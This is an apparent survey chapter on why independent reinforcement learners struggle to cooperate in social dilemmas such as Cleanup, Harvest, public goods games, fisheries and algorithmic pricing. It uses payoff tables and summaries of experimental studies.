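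Cleanup is a public-goods dilemma, in which individuals make a sacrifice to provide a shared resource, while Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which they gain by using one up. To learn to cooperate in Cleanup, an agent must carry out a long series of unrewarded actions, which rarely happens by chance. Cooperating in Harvest only requires holding back, and untrained agents do this by accident because they are bad at finding apples.

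### What the Schelling diagrams show

A payoff table becomes unwieldy with more than two players. A Schelling diagram instead plots two curves, the payoff to one cooperator and the payoff to one defector, against the number of other players who cooperate. Defection is tempting wherever the defector's curve is higher.

The next table gives the numbers for such a diagram in a simplified Cleanup with seven agents. In this version, apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and a cleaner eats half as many apples as a free-rider because it spends half its time at the river. The field produces 300 apples with three cleaners, 500 with four, 600 with five, 650 with six and 680 with seven.

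| Other agents who clean | Apples if the agent cleans | Apples if it free-rides |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 27 | 0 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 |
| 4 | 67 | 100 |
| 5 | 81 | 133 |
| 6 | 97 | 163 |

An agent gets more reward by free-riding when at least three others clean, an incentive known as greed. If exactly two others clean, the agent does better by joining them, because otherwise nobody eats. If fewer than two clean, its choice makes no difference. The game therefore has an equilibrium with three cleaners and four free-riders, as well as one in which nobody cleans.

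Guo and colleagues measured the actual payoff curves with trained policies, taking cooperators from runs with a common reward and defectors from runs with individual rewards. In Cleanup they found greed, and apples grew only if at least three agents cleaned. In Harvest Open they found fear, because an agent earned more by cooperating when all the others did, but more by defecting when some of them defected. A single defector greatly reduced everyone else's returns by eating the last apples in patch after patch.

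These curves make Cleanup look like a many-player Chicken and Harvest like a Stag Hunt, so a selfish agent should not always prefer to defect. But the curves may understate the temptation to defect in Harvest. The defecting policies came from runs in which the agents stripped the orchard early, so they had little practice at exploiting a full one. The cooperating policies had never encountered a defector and held back even more when one was present.

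Hughes and colleagues created cooperating and defecting policies by restricting what agents could do. They made some agents free-ride in Cleanup by taking away their cleaning beam, and made some hold back in Harvest by stopping them from picking apples where few were left. In their diagrams, both games also met the conditions for a social dilemma.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery in Harvest

Perolat and colleagues used four measures to follow a group of learners:

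- Efficiency is the total reward per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents eat their apples. If they eat at a steady rate for 1,000 steps, it is about 500.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play. Agents in this version have a beam that removes its target for 25 steps, with no direct gain or loss of points for either.

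They first trained one deep Q-network alone on a small map, where a randomly moving agent sometimes ate every apple. The trained agent learned to leave enough apples for the patch to recover, and came close to the best possible policy. Agents with its discount factor of 0.99 can therefore learn restraint, at least on a small map.

A lone agent gains from restraint because no other agent can take the apples it leaves. Suppose one apple remains in a patch with five empty squares around it. At the growth rates used by Hughes and colleagues, a new apple appears about every 40 steps. An agent that always leaves one apple and eats the new ones can expect a discounted return of about 2.5 points at γ = 0.99, while eating the last apple earns 1 point and stops the patch from regrowing. But if another agent has a 10% chance of taking the last apple at each step, the expected return from restraint falls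 to 0.2 points. Eating the last apple is better once that chance exceeds about 1.5%.

Perolat and colleagues then trained twelve independent deep Q-networks on a larger map, which a single agent could not deplete alone. The group went through three phases.

Apples stayed plentiful for about the first 900 episodes. The agents began by wandering at random, and the group's efficiency was already close to the highest it would reach. They gradually learned to head for dense patches and stopped using the beam.

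The collapse began at about episode 900. By then the agents were picking apples too quickly for the stock to recover, and the orchard was bare about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability rose again and eventually slightly exceeded their original levels. Peace fell throughout this recovery because scarcity had led agents to start using the beam again, and they kept using it even when apples were less scarce. With fewer agents in play at any time, the apple stock lasted the whole episode. When the researchers disabled the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable and often exhausted the apples early. *Gossip Agents* (2026) likewise attributes the recovery to the exclusion of rivals rather than to voluntary restraint.

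The agents removed each other for individual reward, not to save the orchard. After 3,000 episodes, a policy that fired the beam earned more than one that did not, however many other agents fired. The only equilibrium was for everyone to fire, although the group would have earned the most if seven agents had not fired.

In a further experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It drove the others out of one part of the map and harvested there sustainably, while they depleted most of the rest. It moved less than the others and earned more. When all twelve had beams and walls divided the map into regions with one entrance each, rewards became more unequal, because an agent that learned early to defend a region could keep most of the apples there. On a map where one region was richer than the others, the early leader kept its advantage throughout training.

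This way out depends on what the beam does. In the version by Hughes and colleagues, the beam fines the target 50 points and the user 1 point but leaves both in play, so it does not reduce the number of agents harvesting. Wei, Ogura and colleagues trained two selfish actor-critic agents in a game with such fines (*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, 2022). The pair's reward peaked, then fell and settled at a lower level.

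The contrast between one agent and many also appears without reinforcement learning. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023) let thousands of simulated foragers evolve in a Harvest-like world that never reset. Some of them learned to wait beside food and let it spread. When tested alone, they ate sparingly, but they ate more when newcomers appeared, and then slowed down again. They may have slowed down partly because the world never reset, so a forager's offspring inherited whatever food it left. However, the populations in three of the five runs died out.

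### Two reasons why cleaning earns so little credit

Credit assignment means working out which past action caused a reward and which agent took it. In Cleanup, the problem is partly temporal, because an agent that eats an apple has to connect it with cleaning that happened much earlier. It is also social, because another agent may have done that cleaning, and other agents eat most of the apples that an agent's own cleaning produces.

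Suppose an agent gives up picking 1.5 apples to go to the river, and the trip makes ten extra apples grow an average of 50 steps later. The table shows what the trip is worth at γ = 0.99.

| Share of the new apples the cleaner eats | Value without delay | Value with a 50-step delay |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 10 | 6.1 |
| One in five | 2 | 1.2 |
| One in twenty | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If five agents share the apples equally, the delay and the sharing together make the trip to the river a loss, though neither would alone. An agent that spends much of its time at the river will get less than an equal share. If it gets only one apple in twenty, cleaning is a loss even without the delay, and no improvement in the agent's learning would change that.

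A real learner also has to discover the delayed benefit of cleaning. At its usual settings, PPO directly credits an action for rewards over only about the next 17 steps. With a 50-step delay, most of the credit has to come from the agent's critic, the network that estimates future reward. The critic must learn to predict more reward when the river is cleaner, even though an agent at the river may not be able to see the field.

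Hughes and colleagues found evidence that penalties must be prompt to improve cooperation. They trained five independent actor-critic agents, each on its own reward, and the agents did badly in both games. The researchers then added a penalty for having recently earned more than the others. In Cleanup, this gave free-riders an immediate reason to change, and groups emerged in which two agents did a lot of cleaning. The benefit disappeared when the penalty was delayed. In Harvest, a penalty for having earned less than the others helped by leading agents to fine those who over-harvested. This penalty also worked only if it arrived at the time of the over-harvesting.

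A delayed penalty gives an agent the same reason to change as an immediate one, apart from some extra discounting. The penalty stopped working when it was delayed, which suggests that these agents could not connect their actions with later consequences, and the apples from cleaning also come later. But the experiment does not show that better credit assignment would have made the original agents cooperate, because the penalty changed what they were trying to maximise.

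In a different experiment, Guo and colleagues changed how rewards were shared but not the delay. Each PPO agent gave part of every reward to the others. The ratio in the table is the value to an agent of an apple eaten by one particular other agent, divided by the value of an apple the agent eats itself.

| Ratio | Return in Cleanup | Return in Harvest Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own reward only) | 0 | 67 |
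| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 (common reward) | 970 | 420 |

At a ratio of 0.25, the agents learned to clean even though the apples came no sooner than before, so the delay did not stop PPO from learning in this version. Hughes and colleagues used a different algorithm and map, so delay may have been a bigger obstacle for their agents.

The fall in Cleanup from 1,780 to 970 is another form of the social problem. When all agents receive the same reward, each can earn it without contributing and has trouble telling whether its own actions produced it. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) reports a similar effect with six PPO agents. The total reward was 33% higher when each agent's own reward had a small weight than when only the whole group's reward counted. The best groups had two cleaners and four apple pickers, compared with only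 two pickers under the fully shared reward.

Harvest Open needed far more sharing than Cleanup. Its score hardly changed at a ratio of 0.25, probably because one or two agents can undo everyone else's restraint by taking the last apples. In a version with two separate rooms, where it is harder for one agent to reach every patch, the same ratio raised the return from 71 to 191.

### How a cleaner becomes a harvester

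Suppose one agent happens to start cleaning often. Cleaning brings it no immediate reward, but its critic predicts some reward from every stretch of play. Unless the critic has already learned that a cleaner river leads to more apples, the result is worse than predicted, and the update makes cleaning less likely. When the agent returns to the field and eats, the update makes the moves that took it there more likely.

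The cleaner's work also trains the other agents to free-ride. Whoever is in the field gets the reward from the new apples, so the others learn to stay there and pick faster. The cleaner then finds fewer apples when it returns, which makes cleaning even less worthwhile.

Greed alone would not drive cleaning to zero. In the simplified Cleanup above, an agent gains by cleaning whenever exactly two others clean. If each agent independently cleans 40% of the time, this happens in 31% of cases, and an agent that could judge the full effect of its choice would have a slight reason to clean more. At a cleaning rate of 5%, it happens in 3% of cases, and at 1%, in about one case in 700. Once the immediate reward from collecting apples has made cleaning rare, agents almost never experience the situation that would teach them to clean again. If no apples grow, every reward is zero and the agents have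 nothing to learn from.

A division of labour is hard to keep for the same reason. With four cleaners, each would earn slightly more as a free-rider. If one leaves, the remaining three are at an equilibrium. But independent learners do not coordinate, so two may leave at about the same time, and then the apples stop growing.

Cleaning may be easier to sustain with two agents, because one cleaner can be enough and that cleaner has, in effect, nobody else to rely on. Wei and colleagues trained two selfish agents in Cleanup ten times, and every pair ended with one cleaner and one free-rider. The same happened in ten runs of a harder version, in which the cleaning beam failed half the time. The paper's equality score for the harder version implies that the cleaner ate only about a sixth of the apples. That was still better than eating none, so the split could last, but the pair earned less than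 40% as much reward as agents trained to value equality and each other's reward.

Other pairs have not divided the work as reliably. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) shows two ordinary actor-critic agents competing for apples, though only in a single frame of play. Agents trained with the paper's own method could reward each other, and the cleaner stayed at the river because the harvester rewarded it. In *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations* (2023), both agents hardly cleaned under two methods that let them share rewards, so no apples grew. The agents kept dividing the work under two other methods, in which the harvester continued to pass some of its reward to the cleaner.

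Agents can fail to settle into roles even when they have no conflict of interest. *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested methods on a team of four agents in a small version of Cleanup. Two of the methods failed completely, which the paper attributes to agents switching back and forth between cleaning and collecting.

### Current scores

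The most recent results for independent PPO come from Guo and colleagues and from *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026). The last column gives the return when each agent's reward also depended on what the others earned. Mohamed and colleagues' ranges are 95% confidence intervals over eight runs.

| Study and game | Agents | Networks | Own reward only | Others' rewards included |
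|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, Cleanup | 7 | One shared | 0 | 970 |
| Guo and colleagues, Harvest Open | 7 | One shared | 67 | 420 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Cleanup | 5 | Separate | 248 ± 198 | 1,530 ± 289 |
| Mohamed and colleagues, Harvest | 7 | Separate | 211 ± 2 | 744 ± 128 |

Guo and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks and got almost identical learning curves, so sharing a network does not explain the agents' low scores.

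The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because the maps and growth rules differ. In their main experiments, Mohamed and colleagues let agents see the whole map, while Guo and colleagues let them see only an 11 × 11 window. In Cleanup, the first study trained agents for 5 million steps and the second for 300 million. Any of these differences, or the number of agents, could explain why selfish agents still did some cleaning in one study and earned nothing in the other. The wide interval around 248 also means similar groups ended up cleaning very different amounts.

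In Harvest the selfish agents behaved much more uniformly. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments, they ate their apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average, and the total hardly varied between runs. They seem to have eaten the starting stock and then had almost nothing to do. Each agent got about 30 apples, and the poorest got 28.

Incentives do not fully determine this score. As a control, Mohamed and colleagues added a term that only rescaled each agent's own reward and contained no information about the others. The return rose from 211 to 302, and the average apple was eaten at step 108. The agents were still as selfish as before, so some of the depletion in the baseline must come from how they learned.

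High totals can also come from arrangements that no selfish agent would accept. In the Cleanup groups that earned 1,530, the two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing throughout training. One type of Harvest agent that valued the others' rewards earned 657 in total, but about 560 of that went to a single agent. The other six averaged about 16 apples each, roughly half what they would have had if everyone had grabbed what they could. A high total in Cleanup does not require such inequality, since another group earned 1,353 while its five agents shared the apples and the cleaning roughly equally.

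Large language models also struggle with these games, even though they choose actions by reasoning about the game rather than learning from its rewards by trial and error. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, in versions of both games with hidden rules. Every team of five eventually exhausted the apples in Harvest, and fewer and fewer agents cleaned the river in Cleanup. In teams that mixed different models, one cooperative agent could keep the river clean, to its own disadvantage, but could not stop the others from depleting the orchard.

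## More agents and less visibility

Cleanup and Harvest usually involve five or more agents, and many versions let each agent see only the area around it. Both features can weaken the connection between an agent's actions and how the others later treat it.

### One contribution among many

The effect of group size is easiest to calculate in a linear public goods game with a fixed multiplier m. When one of N agents puts 1 point into the pot, each agent receives m/N points, so contributing changes the contributor's reward by m/N − 1 and the group's total reward by m − 1. The game is a social dilemma when m is between 1 and N.

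At m = 3, an agent that contributes one point loses a net 0.4 points in a group of five and 0.75 in a group of twelve, while the group gains a net 2 points in both cases. In a pair, the contributor would get back 1.5 points, so there would be no dilemma.

An agent loses more by contributing in a larger group because more agents share the same benefit. If m grew with the group so that m/N stayed at 0.6, a contributor would lose 0.4 points at any group size, and the group's gain would rise from 2 points with five agents to 6.2 with twelve. Only one agent can eat each apple, so Cleanup and Harvest are closer to the case where m is fixed, unless the map grows with the group.

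Mohamed and colleagues also tested a game in which an agent loses the same number of points for helping at every group size. In Escape Room, each agent chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. An agent loses 1 point for pulling the lever. If at least half of the agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and each agent standing there receives 10 points. The best possible average is 4.5 points per agent with either two or twelve agents, but independent PPO agents earned about 0 at every size tested in this range. Adding agents could not make the outcome worse, because pulling the lever benefits only others even in a pair. Agents whose rewards also depended on what the others earned reached the best possible average at every size, although the researchers tuned the settings separately for each size.

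### A small effect in a noisy reward

A larger group also makes the benefit of contributing harder to detect. Suppose an agent pays its point immediately and receives its share of the pot later, much as a cleaner gives up apples now and may find more afterwards. The agent sees the cost exactly. Its contribution adds m/N to the later payment, but that payment also varies with the contributions of the other N − 1 agents. If each of them contributes half the time, this variation has a standard deviation of

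(m/N) × √(N − 1) / 2

The factor m/N appears in both the effect and the noise, so it cancels. An agent that contributes half the time needs about 4(N − 1) rounds for the effect to be twice its standard error. The last column of the table assumes an exploration rate of 0.1.

| Agents | Change in own reward from contributing (m = 3) | Rounds needed to detect own share of the benefit | Steps in which nobody explores |
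|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.50 | 4 | 81% |
| 5 | −0.40 | 16 | 59% |
| 12 | −0.75 | 44 | 28% |
| 64 | −0.95 | 252 | 0.1% |

In the groups of five or more, an agent that detected the benefit would still do better by free-riding. If the cost and benefit arrive in a single reward, agents in larger groups learn to free-ride sooner. At m = 3, an agent in a group of five needs about 36 rounds to detect that contributing lowers its reward, while an agent in a group of twelve needs 5.

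Noise is more of an obstacle when contributing benefits the contributor. Suppose m = 1.2N, so that a contributor gains 0.2 points overall. By the same calculation, an agent needs 576 rounds to detect this gain in a group of five and 1,584 in a group of twelve. Until then, it may stop contributing even though contributing is in its own interest.

Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a related limit for agents that share a goal. In their example, each of n agents has two actions, one of which is right. A learner that sees only the group's average reward can need a number of trials almost proportional to n, because the average can take only n + 1 values and so gives little information about which of the 2ⁿ combinations of actions is right. If the learner sees each agent's reward separately, the number of trials can grow as slowly as the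 logarithm of n. Agents in a social dilemma receive separate rewards, but these mainly speed up learning about private gains, including the gain from defecting.

The difficulty can also grow much faster than the number of agents. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) states that the probability of a correct gradient step decreases exponentially as agents are added. We would expect exponential growth in difficulty when a reward requires everyone to act correctly at once. If the pot paid out only when all agents contributed, and the others each did so half the time, an agent's contribution would be rewarded on average once in 16 attempts with five agents and once in 2,048 with twelve. In the linear game, every contribution counts, so the number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

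The noise may hardly matter in very small groups. When Lee and colleagues compared independent algorithms in a two-player version of Space Invaders, the agents did about as well with a shared team reward as with individual rewards.

Averaging over more agents can weaken learning, as happened with one of Mohamed and colleagues' methods. The method left each agent's reward unchanged but weighted the agent's policy updates by how well the others were doing on average. In Escape Room, it reached the best total reward with two agents, 69% of that with ten and none of it with twelve.

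### Experiments with more learners

Danassis and colleagues trained groups of 2 to 64 independent PPO agents to fish from a shared stock. At each step, each agent chose an effort between 0 and 1. Its catch was proportional to its effort and to the current stock, and the remaining fish then reproduced. An episode ended after 500 steps, or earlier if the fish ran out.

The researchers made the natural stock proportional to the number of agents, so larger groups did not start with fewer fish per agent. They also varied how plentiful the fish were. At a stock level of 1, the fish barely survive if everyone always fishes at full effort. At lower levels, according to the model's equations, they survive if average effort stays below the stock level, such as below 70% at a level of 0.7. The table shows averages over eight runs.

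| Agents | Episode length, stock level 0.7 | Episode length, stock level 0.9 | Catch per agent, stock level 1.0 | Catch per agent, stock level 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 500 | 112 | 140 |
| 8 | 499 | 500 | 60 | 131 |
| 16 | 500 | 500 | 37 | 131 |
| 32 | 71 | 275 | 19 | 131 |
| 64 | 10 | 53 | 5 | 131 |

At a stock level of 1.2, groups of 8 and 64 did equally well. At 1.0, no group used up the fish, but the catch per agent fell steeply as groups grew. All agents in the groups of 32 and 64 fished at more than two-thirds of full effort, which kept the stock low. A steady effort of about 68% would have given each agent a catch of roughly 130, according to the model's equations.

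Larger groups had as many fish per agent as smaller ones, but each agent had less influence on the stock. If one agent raises its effort from 60% to 100%, the average effort rises by 20 percentage points in a group of two, but by only 0.6 points in a group of 64. An agent in the larger group therefore has less reason to hold back and is less able to detect what its restraint achieves. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

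Adding agents to a map of fixed size also makes it more crowded, which could lower rewards by itself. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) trained selfish PPO agents in groups of two, four and eight. In Harvest, the groups of two earned more than a central policy trained to maximise the total reward. According to the paper, the grid was so wide that two agents did not get in each other's way, so there was hardly a dilemma.

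Two agents can still face a strong dilemma in Harvest. In a two-agent version in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, each agent earned about 0.3 points a step if both waited for apples to regrow and did not stun each other, but only 0.06 if both stunned each other and took all the apples. We can't infer which way of playing selfish learners would adopt from this comparison.

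The payoffs can also change with group size. In the many-player Prisoner's Dilemma from *Formal Contracts*, n agents each receive n points if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. If only some defect, the defectors get n + 1 and the cooperators get 0. When the others choose at random, defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating with two agents but 8.9 points more with eight. Selfish agents fell far short of the best total at all three sizes, but agents in larger groups also had a stronger incentive to defect.

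Methods that promote cooperation may also work less well in larger groups. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports that three agents that could learn to reward one another cooperated in Cleanup within 2 million steps, but that the method was less effective with more agents.

A large population is less of a problem if each agent interacts with only a few others. *Evolution of cooperation in the public goods game with Q-learning* (2024) placed 10,000 Q-learners on a grid and had them play public goods games in groups of five neighbours. Cooperation began to emerge at a multiplier of about 3.29, although an agent lost 0.34 of every point it contributed. When agents could also opt out, the threshold fell to about 2.02.

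### Three ways to miss a defection

Reciprocity gives an agent a reason to cooperate only if its partner is sufficiently more likely to cooperate after the agent cooperates than after it defects (the threshold is 35 percentage points in the running example at γ = 0.96). Poor visibility can reduce this difference in several ways.

The partner may not see the defection. Suppose a tit-for-tat partner sees the agent's move with probability v and otherwise assumes that it cooperated. Cooperating then raises the probability that the partner cooperates next by v, so the agent gains from cooperating only if its partner sees at least 35% of its moves. In gridworlds, agents may see less than this. A 15 × 15 window covers at most 37% of the map that Mohamed and colleagues used for Harvest, and an agent still has to recognise a defection when the defector is in its window.

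Other agents may see the damage without knowing who caused it. A bare patch in Harvest does not show which agent took the last apple. The others can then punish only the whole group. For instance, every agent can contribute to a public good until someone fails to, then never contribute again. With m = 3 and no accidental failures to contribute, this threat deters free-riding if γ is above 0.17 in a group of five or 0.27 in a group of twelve.

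Exploration undermines such collective punishment. At an exploration rate of 0.1, each agent accidentally fails to contribute in 5% of rounds. Contributing spares an agent from punishment only if all the others contribute too, which happens in 95% of rounds with two agents, 81% with five, 57% with twelve and 4% with 64. In the remaining rounds, the group punishes the agent whatever it did. If the others could identify the free-rider and punish only that agent, their accidents would not weaken an agent's incentive to contribute in this way.

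The partner may also forget the defection. A network without memory responds only to what it currently observes, so it cannot retaliate against a defector that has left its view. Some defections leave a trace, such as a dirty river, but the trace does not identify the defector. Free-riding in Cleanup is especially hard to recognise without memory, because no single image shows that an agent has not cleaned for 200 steps.

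Better information makes reciprocity possible, but selfish learners may still not learn to reciprocate. The naive learners that Foerster and colleagues studied defected even though they saw both players' last moves perfectly.

### Local views, memory and a common signal

Mohamed and colleagues' selfish agents did poorly in Cleanup and Harvest even though they could see the whole map. The full view helped them see defections, but they could not identify the defectors because the observations marked all other agents in the same way. They also could not remember defectors because their networks had no memory.

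The researchers then limited each agent's view to 15 × 15 squares and trained the agents for 7 million steps instead of 5 million, because all types of agent learned more slowly. They also tested recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier observations. In Cleanup, memory raised production and made returns more equal among agents whose policy updates gave weight to how the others were doing. These agents already had a reason to help one another, so the result does not show that memory would make selfish agents cooperate.

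A narrow view can even make a useful method harmful. Some agents were penalized for being ahead of the others, and the comparison included a forecast of the others' future earnings. With a full view, the forecast doubled the return in Cleanup, because agents no longer treated a cleaner as far behind. When the view was narrow, the forecast destroyed cooperation, because each agent's window showed a different part of the map and the forecasts indicated inequalities that did not exist.

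Seeing others' rewards mattered less. Mohamed and colleagues had some agents estimate those rewards, in effect, as what they would have earned in the other agent's place. In Cleanup, agents whose objective penalized inequality earned 1,353 with these estimates and 964 with the true rewards. In Harvest, agents whose objective included the others' success earned 416 with estimates and 657 with true rewards. A purely selfish agent's objective doesn't include others' rewards, so showing it those rewards would not by itself give it a motive to cooperate.

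Memory does not always help, even when agents share a goal. It helped Lee and colleagues' independent learners tell each other where to go, but a recurrent DQN did worse than an ordinary one in Space Invaders, where the agents could observe the full game state.

Each agent in Danassis and colleagues' fishery saw only its own previous effort and catch. It could have inferred the size of the stock, because catch divided by effort is proportional to it, but it could not tell who had overfished or whose turn it was to hold back.

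The researchers then gave all agents a common signal, a repeating sequence of arbitrary numbers that contained no information about the fish or the other agents. At a stock level of 1.0, the average catch in groups of 64 rose from 5 to 84. At 0.7, groups of 32 kept the fishery going for all 500 steps, up from 71. In one run with four agents, two fished at some signal values and the other two at the rest. Without the signal, all four agents in the same setting fished at every step, at an average effort of about 40%.

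The agents with the signal were just as selfish and knew no more about one another's behaviour, so much of the earlier loss must have come from poor coordination. Even with the signal, groups of 64 depleted the fish at stock levels of 0.8 and below, and agents trained with another algorithm, DDPG, found no sustainable policy in any setting.

### When more information makes cooperation rarer

In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) varied which agents could meet and what they knew. They trained 32 independent deep Q-learners to play the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomly chosen neighbours in a network. An agent that cooperated lost 0.1 points, and its partner gained 0.5. Each agent saw only its partner's last move, which the partner might have made against another agent.

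The researchers trained agents on 100 networks of each of three types. In networks with random links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection once agents had more than about six neighbours on average, which corresponds to a 20% chance of each possible link existing. Adding links also increased defection in networks where a few agents had many neighbours.

In the third type, the number of links stayed the same and only their arrangement varied. Mutual defection stayed below 60% when the average path between two agents was longer than 3.5 links, but could exceed 90% when it was shorter than 3. Son and colleagues suggest that defection spreads faster through networks with short paths.

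They compare having more neighbours to having a lower discount factor, because an agent with more neighbours is less likely to keep meeting partners with the same strategy. This explanation seems incomplete, since an agent's next partner sees its last move, whoever that partner is. At the discount factor they used, 0.99, cooperating would bring a higher return than defecting if just over a fifth of partners copied the agent's last move and the rest ignored it.

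The agents' limited input may also have mattered. An agent did not see its own last move, which its next partner responded to, so one-step Q-learning could not directly connect a defection with punishment a round later. If two agents keep meeting and rarely change their behaviour, cooperation may still coincide with high rewards, but this association would probably weaken as partners become more varied.

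In a second experiment, any agent could choose any other as its partner. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) had described why this can help cooperation. A defector earns more now, but its record may put off other agents. Cooperating risks exploitation but may attract better partners. Son and colleagues showed agents each candidate's last 1, 5 or 10 moves, with or without an ID number, and ran each version 20 times.

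Without identities, the final level of mutual cooperation did not differ significantly with the length of the record. Cooperation spread rapidly within the first 50,000 rounds when the record held one move, but took about 100,000 rounds to peak when it held 5 or 10. Son and colleagues explain that a longer record helps defectors find partners who always cooperate and avoid those who retaliate.

Adding identities to a one-move record reduced mutual cooperation to below 30%. A defector then had to learn only how to exploit the partner it had chosen, while a cooperator attracted many partners and had to learn separately to retaliate against each one that exploited it. With records of 5 or 10 moves, mutual cooperation recovered to more than half of all interactions, probably because agents relied more on behaviour and less on identity. The networks that Weis and colleagues trained on a mixture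 of partners also defected when told who their partner was.

Agents can also learn how to judge another agent's record. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026), each agent forms an opinion of others from gossip and revises it after playing them. It learns how to assign reputations and how to act on them at the same time. According to the paper, this can make learning unstable because each skill depends on the other.

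## When independent learners cooperate or collude without being designed to

Some of the clearest cases of cooperation between independent learners come from economics, where the agents set prices for competing sellers. The agents cooperate by keeping prices high, which economists call collusion. There are usually only a few agents, and each may see exactly what the others charged.

### Two sellers with memory

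In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners to sell similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller gains by changing its price alone, was about 1.47. The price that would maximise their joint profit was about 1.92. If the sellers could choose only between these two prices, they would face a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows a seller's profit per 100 potential customers, calculated from the study's demand formula.

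| | Rival charges 1.92 | Rival charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge 1.92 | 33.8 | 11.8 |
| Charge 1.47 | 36.8 | 22.3 |

In the experiment, each agent chose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the price that maximizes joint profit. It saw both prices from the previous round and kept its own table of 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor was 0.95, and the exploration rate started at 1 and fell towards zero. Training continued until the price with the highest Q-value had not changed in any state for either agent for 100,000 rounds. This took about 850,000 rounds on average at medium settings.

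Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain, which is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at the highest joint profit. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule, and the average gain was between 70% and 90% for every one. In their main experiment it was 85%, so each seller earned about 44% more than under competition.

The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four, partly because learning became harder. Each agent's table grew to about 50,000 values with three sellers and over 750,000 with four, while the exploration schedule stayed the same. When the researchers gave three sellers more exploration and a lower learning rate, the gain rose to about 75%. Collusion weakened most when one seller entered and left the market at random, which reduced the gain to below 60%.

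High prices alone do not show that the agents had learned to deter each other from undercutting, so Calvano and colleagues forced one trained agent to cut its price for a single round and then let both follow their learned strategies. If both had been charging 1.78, a cut to 1.60 would raise the deviating agent's profit by about 10% in that round, according to the demand formula. In the next round, the rival cut its own price by about 13%, to 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut lowered the deviating agent's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

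The agents' strategies punished a deviation briefly and then restored cooperation, as win-stay, lose-shift does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents never learned grim trigger, under which a single accidental deviation would have started a lasting price war.

The agents also priced almost competitively when they had no reason to price higher. Their profit gain dropped to 16% at a discount factor of 0.35, and it was similarly small when they could not see past prices. The gaps between the available prices could alone account for a gain of about 12%.

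### Cooperation without memory

Learners can also cooperate when they have no memory and so cannot punish anyone. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, by Banchio and Mantegazza, explains how this happens in a game where two agents each have 2 points and can invest them in a shared pool. The pool is multiplied by g, a number between 1 and 2, and the agents split it equally. An agent that does not invest keeps its 2 points and still gets half the pool.

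At g = 1.8, both agents earn 3.6 if both invest and 2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor earns 1.8 and the other earns 3.8. Investing is therefore cooperation, and defecting always earns 0.2 points more. With an exploration rate of 0.1, two Q-learners can nevertheless go through the following cycle:

1. Both agents usually cooperate and earn 3.6. Now and then one defects at random and earns 3.8, so its value for defecting slowly rises.
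2. Agent 1's value for defecting overtakes its value for cooperating, and it starts to defect.
3. Agent 2 now earns only 1.8 by cooperating. Its value for cooperating soon drops below its value for defecting, and it defects too.
4. Both agents earn 2. They update the value of defecting in 95% of rounds, so it falls quickly. They try cooperating in only 5% of rounds, so its value stays close to what it was when both cooperated.
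5. The value of defecting falls below the value of cooperating for both agents at almost the same time. They return to cooperation together, earn 3.6 again, and the cycle restarts.

The last step depends on timing, because an agent that returned to cooperation alone would earn 1.8 and soon defect again. The agents explore independently, but their rewards depend on what both do, so their estimates rise and fall together. Banchio and Mantegazza call this link spontaneous coupling.

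The periods of defection are short. According to the paper's equations, at g = 1.8 and an exploration rate of 0.1, the gap between the two values moves back towards cooperation about 130 times as fast as it moves towards defection. The agents therefore value cooperation more highly than defection about 99% of the time. Unlike metastable cooperation, which eventually collapses, this pattern can continue indefinitely.

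Frequent exploration stops the cycle because it keeps the value of the neglected action up to date. For two agents that start with identical values, mutual defection is certain only if the exploration rate is at least

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

This is the same threshold that Geng and colleagues found for the donation game, because investing lowers an agent's payoff by 2 − g and raises its partner's by g.

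| Growth factor g | Gain from defecting | Exploration rate that guarantees defection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 18% |
| 1.4 | 0.6 | 35% |
| 1.6 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 67% |

At g = 1.8, the agents would have to act at random about two-thirds of the time (Banchio and Mantegazza round this to 70%), but researchers typically use a rate of 10% or less. Below the threshold, a pair of agents can end up in the cycle or in lasting defection, depending on its starting values.

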